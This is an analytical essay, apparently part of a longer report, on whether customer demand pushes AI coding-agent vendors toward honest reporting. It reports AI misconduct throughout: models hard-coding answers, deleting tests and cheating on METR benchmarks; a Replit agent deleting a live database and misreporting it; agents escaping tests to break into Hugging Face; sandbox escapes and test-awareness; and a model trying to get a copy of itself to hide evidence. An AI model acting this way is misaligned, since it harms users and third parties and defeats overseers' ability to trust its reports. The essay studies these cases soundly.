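Claude Code's share doubled in about half a year, but the surveys of product shares don't establish that honest reporting was the reason. They didn't measure whether its reports were more accurate than its rivals' during those months, whether users noticed, or whether those who noticed were more likely to switch.

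Much else changed at the same time. According to News Anyway, Anthropic added to Claude Code the ability to operate other programs in March, scheduled tasks in April and a view for managing several sessions in May. OpenAI changed how it charged for Codex in April. By caleb.software's count, Anthropic had released 244 versions of Claude Code by 21 September, close to one a day, and more than three quarters of them changed the model's standing instructions or tool descriptions, either of which can affect how an agent behaves and reports.

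Publicity also contributed to Codex's growth. Between January and May–July, the share of developers who had heard of Codex rose from 27% to 65%. In January, about 11% of those who had heard of it used it at work. At that rate, wider awareness alone would have raised use at work from 3% to about 7%. It reached 16%, so developers who knew about Codex also became more likely to use it, perhaps because of the new app, the models or the price. Awareness can't explain the losses of Copilot and Cursor, since more people had heard of both by the middle of the year.

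Bundling favours some products regardless of quality. A ChatGPT subscriber can use Codex without buying anything else, and a company with a Microsoft contract can add Copilot with little paperwork.

JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports that 42% of developers who mainly used Codex had agents write over 80% of their code, compared with 32% of those who mainly used Claude Code. JetBrains suggests that Codex attracts advanced users who want better value, because it has historically had higher usage limits. Under the cost model, people who delegate most have the most to gain from honest reports, unless they still check everything. If JetBrains is right, though, these users chose Codex for how much work they could get for their money. This is JetBrains' interpretation of the pattern, and it doesn't say that it asked users why they chose Codex.

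Some evidence counts against the honesty explanation. Claude Code's share rose from about 3% in April–June 2025 to 39% a year later, even though Reddit users complained that Claude 4 removed failing tests and overstepped its instructions. But later models may have behaved better, and we don't know how much faster the product would have grown without such failures.

Stories about mass switching are a poor guide too. Webnews announced that Codex had overtaken Claude Code, but JetBrains found more than twice as many developers using Claude Code as Codex in May–July. Both vendors could lose some well-known users while gaining many others. The stories also use "trust" loosely. ZDNet Korea reports that competition has moved from performance towards operational trust, meaning security, predictable costs and uptime. A product could offer all three and still falsely report that it had run tests.

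### Revenue after the summer's incidents

OpenAI's revenue seems to have risen after July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, but the published figures are too uncertain to show how customers reacted. The Business Times reported annualised revenue above $40 billion on 13 August. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, relied on unnamed sources for its 29 September figure of nearly $70 billion. An increase of about 75% in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, and the two reports may not have measured the same thing.

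Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives a figure for the end of July, which is too early to reflect customers' reactions.

Even accurate figures would be little evidence of how much customers value honest reporting. The harm fell mainly on third parties, so most customers had no false report or damaged project of their own to object to. The totals also cover everything each company sells, and OpenAI began releasing a more capable model in early September. Figures for the coding products alone aren't comparable. Amplifying's *Claude Code vs OpenAI Codex* lists annualised revenue for Claude Code (more than $2.5 billion) but weekly users for Codex (more than five million).

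### Market data that would isolate honesty

According to *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), the research company SlashData has surveyed 2,393 professional developers about 20 AI coding products, covering trustworthiness, task quality, adoption and satisfaction. If it surveyed the same people again a year later, it could start to test whether they were more likely to keep a product they had rated as trustworthy than a less trusted one with equal task quality and a similar price. It would also need to ask a narrower question, such as how often the agent had claimed to test something it hadn't, because people may call a product trustworthy just because its code works.

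Developers who already use two agents could provide better evidence. With their permission, researchers could match session logs from both products and see which agent developers use next after a failure. For example, developers might switch agents after 20% of the failures that the first agent admitted and 35% of those it reported as successes. If the tasks were similar, the 15-point difference would be a response to the false reports rather than the failures. The comparison would miss false reports that nobody noticed, which buyers wouldn't penalize either.

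Vendors are best placed to run the trial of corrected reports proposed earlier, because they could include thousands of paying customers and compare renewals over the following months. If they also varied the price, they could estimate how much customers would pay for accurate reports.

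## What vendors fix, advertise and withhold

Vendors of coding agents can see complaints, cancellations and usage data that outsiders can't, so what they fix, advertise or withhold is indirect evidence of what they think customers want. But a vendor may also make its agent more honest to follow its own safety policy, head off regulation or end bad publicity.

The timing of a vendor's response can hint at its motive. A vendor responding to customers will usually act after they complain and then tell them about the improvement. A vendor following a safety policy may act on its own tests before any customer has met the problem, while one reacting to bad publicity tends to respond quickly to a single well-known failure. Regulatory pressure is the hardest motive to recognise, since a company may act early, hoping to avoid a new rule.

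### Test cheating by Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with a system card, a document describing the model's safety tests and known faults. In it, Anthropic warned that after several failed attempts at a general solution, the model sometimes hard-coded the expected values or changed the tests. The model often marked the special case with a comment, so a developer who read the code closely could find it.

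In its May 2025 launch post for Claude 4, Anthropic claimed that the new models were 65% less likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that particularly invited them. If the older model cheated on 20 of 100 such tasks, the new ones would cheat on about seven. Reddit users complained that Claude 4 removed failing tests, which suggests that the problem had shrunk but not disappeared.

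Anthropic described the fault on the day it released the model, so it didn't need customers to point it out. Its researchers also had a reason to fix it, because a model that cheats during training learns less about solving problems. There is no sign that regulators played a part. However, Anthropic put the 65% figure in a launch post, which suggests that it expected customers to care.

Customers who objected to test cheating may have cared mostly about getting code that worked. A hard-coded answer fails when the input changes, so even a customer who wants only capability has good reason to object. Anthropic's claim was also about how often the models took shortcuts, and an agent could take fewer shortcuts without becoming more likely to report the ones it still takes.

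### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an application with the agent of Replit, a browser-based service for writing and running programs. By his account on X, he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. He had already caught it inventing data and misreporting test results.

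The agent had broken a limit that Lemkin had set and then given a false account of the damage. Unusually, the account made the damage sound worse than it was. If Lemkin had believed it, he would have lost the data for good.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable in a response on X, offered a refund and announced several changes. Replit began automatically separating the development database from the live one, and started work on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing the code. It also made the agent search Replit's documentation, because the agent had lacked information about how restoring worked.

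Most of these changes limit the damage a misbehaving agent can do. Only the documentation search addresses false statements, and it would help with those about Replit's service, not with invented data or test results. Replit may have thought customers cared more about their data than about the agent's honesty. Or making a model truthful may be much harder than separating two databases, which can be done in a weekend.

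Publicity is the most likely reason Replit acted so quickly. Lemkin had a large audience among the founders Replit wants as customers, and his posts drew press coverage around the world. Customer demand is hard to separate from publicity here, since many readers of the story were potential customers. An ordinary user with the same complaint might have waited much longer, but there is no way to tell from this case.

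### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code had become worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

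| Change | Purpose | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Older reasoning deleted when a user resumed an idle session | Cheaper and faster resumption | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less | Fewer tokens | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

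The software was supposed to delete older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn too. The agent kept working, but without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.

In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the models themselves did not cause the problems. He had 11 idle sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Anthropic had regarded idle sessions as an unusual case, and its tests had missed the bug.

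The change in reasoning effort is the most useful of the three as evidence of preferences because it traded some intelligence for speed. Users told Anthropic that they would rather have intelligence by default and choose less effort for simple tasks, and Anthropic sided with them. But any user could already have switched back to high effort, and most stayed on medium even after Anthropic added notices about the setting. Perhaps the users who complained cared more than the rest, or perhaps people rarely change a default.

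The instruction to "keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail" bears more directly on honest reporting. The limit could have led the agent to leave out a failed test or an unchecked part of the work, although the agent could also have used the exception to include them.

Anthropic withdrew the instruction after broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, which it treated as a loss of intelligence. In its explanation, Anthropic didn't say whether the shorter messages were less accurate or complete. It also promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might reduce intelligence, but made no similar promise about the accuracy of reports. This shows that Anthropic was watching intelligence most closely in this episode, although users' complaints had also been mostly about quality.

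This case is the best evidence of the four that customer demand drove a vendor's response. Anthropic thanked users for their reports and reset everyone's usage limits, and nothing suggests that it was following a safety policy or responding to regulators. Many of the complaints were public, which must have added some pressure. Claude Code's user base still grew strongly in the first half of the year, so Anthropic wasn't simply reacting to a mass departure.

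The delay is discouraging for anyone who hopes complaints will make agents more honest. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't tell the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, and its internal tests didn't reproduce the problems. Users can easily see when an agent forgets things but may not notice when it reports something false, so a vendor would probably take even longer to recognise a pattern of false reports.

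### Bugs between the model and the harness

Anthropic accepted that its harness was at fault, but users and developers don't always agree on when a harness is at fault. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers bugs that appear only when the model responds in a particular way and the harness handles the response badly. In one, a Codex subagent ignored its assigned task, acted as if it were the main agent and started creating subagents of its own.

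The researchers began with 32,373 reports and requests filed on GitHub up to April 2026 about Codex, Gemini CLI and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They filtered out feature requests, installation problems and reports with little discussion, then read the remaining 3,037 and found 255 bugs of this kind, or 8.4%.

The triggers include ignored instructions and invented claims, which Zhang and colleagues mostly excluded from their study of bug reports. Many of the bugs silently produce wrong results that look plausible. Users often proposed guardrails in the harness, meaning checks or limits that don't depend on the model behaving well. Developers sometimes blamed the model instead or were slow to respond.

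It makes little difference to a Codex user which part is at fault, because OpenAI makes both. LangChain's and CrewAI's developers can't retrain another company's model, but they could add a guardrail, which is presumably why users asked for one.

A slow response is weak evidence that vendors don't care. These bugs depend on what the model happens to write, the length of the conversation and the state of the user's files, so a developer may be unable to reproduce them. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues excluded reports that had drawn neither several commenters nor a linked code change, so developers may be less responsive overall than the study suggests.

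The users' proposals are also only a stated preference. A guardrail can make the agent slower, and proposing one doesn't show that users would accept the delay. Many guardrails would not make reporting more honest. For example, a limit on the number of subagents an agent can create would have stopped the Codex bug without making its reports more accurate.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced the fourth decision after a summer in which its agents repeatedly went far beyond their tasks. In July 2026, agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that agents also got into Australia's public health insurance system, a packaging service for Ruby programs and a German coding forum, and targeted websites of two US government agencies. In more than 50 cases, agents took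 images that ChatGPT users had supplied and posted them to photo-sharing sites. In July, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned for October and expected to put into ChatGPT and Codex. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in Reuters' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* that the model had improved on "laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it reported its work to users. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and didn't always accurately disclose its actions.

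OpenAI held back a model that was better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within scope and reporting honestly. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Jain acknowledged that safety and alignment involve a trade-off. Part of the difficulty is that persistence can help or harm. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it is still hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. For example, an agent that can't reach a database might give up too early, or it might find a password that nobody meant it to use.

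Customers never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can't have complained about it. OpenAI may have expected complaints, but it cited safety as its reason for withholding the model and said that its bar is extremely high for models it ships to users. That explanation is consistent with both a safety policy and fear of another embarrassing incident.

OpenAI was under strong pressure from publicity and regulation at the time. It had told The New York Times about the government websites a week earlier, and Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. It also had investors to reassure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until the next year. Because OpenAI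 had so many other motives, its decision reveals little about how much customers would pay for honest reports.

The decision was also a smaller setback for OpenAI than it might seem. OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, and Engadget reports that it kept the base model for later versions, which it planned to train with rewards for the right behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new version than they would have with an October launch. But OpenAI lost the chance to show GPT-6.1 Astra at its developer conference.

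The successor wasn't more honest in every respect. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Omitting a known obstacle is a failure of honest reporting even if every statement in the report is true.

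That comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 could still be much better than the model OpenAI withheld. The quoted sentence also doesn't show how large the difference was. Still, OpenAI released a more capable model knowing that it was worse at honest reporting than the one it replaced. The company seems to require a minimum level of honest reporting and, above that level, to accept some loss of honesty when capability and efficiency improve. Jain's word "bar" fits that reading. If OpenAI judges its customers correctly, many of them have a similar attitude. But OpenAI competes closely with Anthropic, and may also have felt unable to wait for a further fix.

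### What launch posts put first

Launch posts are better evidence of what a vendor thinks will attract customers than system cards are, because a vendor writes system cards largely for researchers and regulators. These are the openings of three posts from the autumn of 2026:

| Model | Claims that come first | Honesty, scope or safety |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | "Most intelligent and aligned", then benchmark scores | Result of a scope test, early in the post |
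| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Coding, reasoning and vision | Clearer communication, then speed and price, then safety |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November) | Professional work, with better results from fewer tokens | Safety is the sixth of seven headings |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mentions alignment, meaning roughly that a model does what people intend, in its first sentence. After the benchmark scores, the company tells customers they can delegate with more confidence and describes a new test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a very hard or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

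OpenAI made this prominent claim about scope discipline less than two months after the Hugging Face attack, when any customer might have wondered whether its agents were safe to use. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opened with professional work and cost instead. The change suggests that publicity had influenced the September opening, though OpenAI also had a better result to advertise then, and vendors don't usually open a launch post with a quality that has got slightly worse.

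Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with engineering and scientific achievements, such as software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. It then reports that testers found the models clearer communicators than earlier versions. Clearer communication may help users understand what an agent did, but a clear report can also be false. The post next covers a speed increase of up to 30% and a lower price, and then safety.

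None of the three posts opens with a claim that the model reports its work truthfully. The system cards devote more space to the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users, which includes a test of "coding deception" and another with a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". A buyer who wants to compare agents on honesty would have to read documents like these, and few buyers are likely to.

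Vendors may leave honesty out of their headlines because they don't think it sells, but they could have other reasons. Saying that a new model misreports less often reminds customers that the old one misreported. Customers also can't easily check the claim, whereas they will soon notice a lower price. Vendors do sometimes make such claims, as Anthropic did with its 65% figure for Claude 4. But that was an improvement in capability as well as honesty, because code that cheats on tests usually doesn't work.

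Scope discipline may be easier to advertise, since a vendor can count how often an agent exceeds its limits. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain an agent), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

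That is a large improvement within one year, and Anthropic must have worked for it. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model might stay inside a sandbox partly because it has detected a test.

### How a capability score can hide cheating

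Customers who choose by benchmark score can end up rewarding dishonest work without knowing it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
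|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A smaller example shows why the three methods give different results. Suppose a model solves five of ten tasks, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the three tasks it cheated on are excluded, the rate is five out of seven, or 71%. In METR's case, the gap was much wider because the model cheated on several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate.

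METR counted it as cheating when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, but noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

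METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The lowest could understate the model's ability, because it counts every case of cheating as a failure, even though the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks properly. The highest would badly mislead a customer, because the model reached it partly by finding answers that wouldn't exist in real work. Someone who pays for code that calculates sales tax, for example, has no hidden file with the right answer for the agent to find.

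Customers can't tell how much of a published score came from solved problems unless the vendor also reports how often the model cheated. The two estimates that include all the data differ by a factor of about 24. If two vendors used different rules, the less honest model could easily score higher, and a customer who switched to it would appear in the sales figures to prefer capability.

Even changes in the amount of cheating detected are hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. The same doubt applies to reductions that vendors have announced, such as the fall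 from 48% to zero in OpenAI's scope test.

Vendors can also influence what outsiders publish. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions or tone, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. To its credit, OpenAI approved a post that gave an unflattering account of its own model. Customers still can't know whether other vendors have used such a right to keep a result private.
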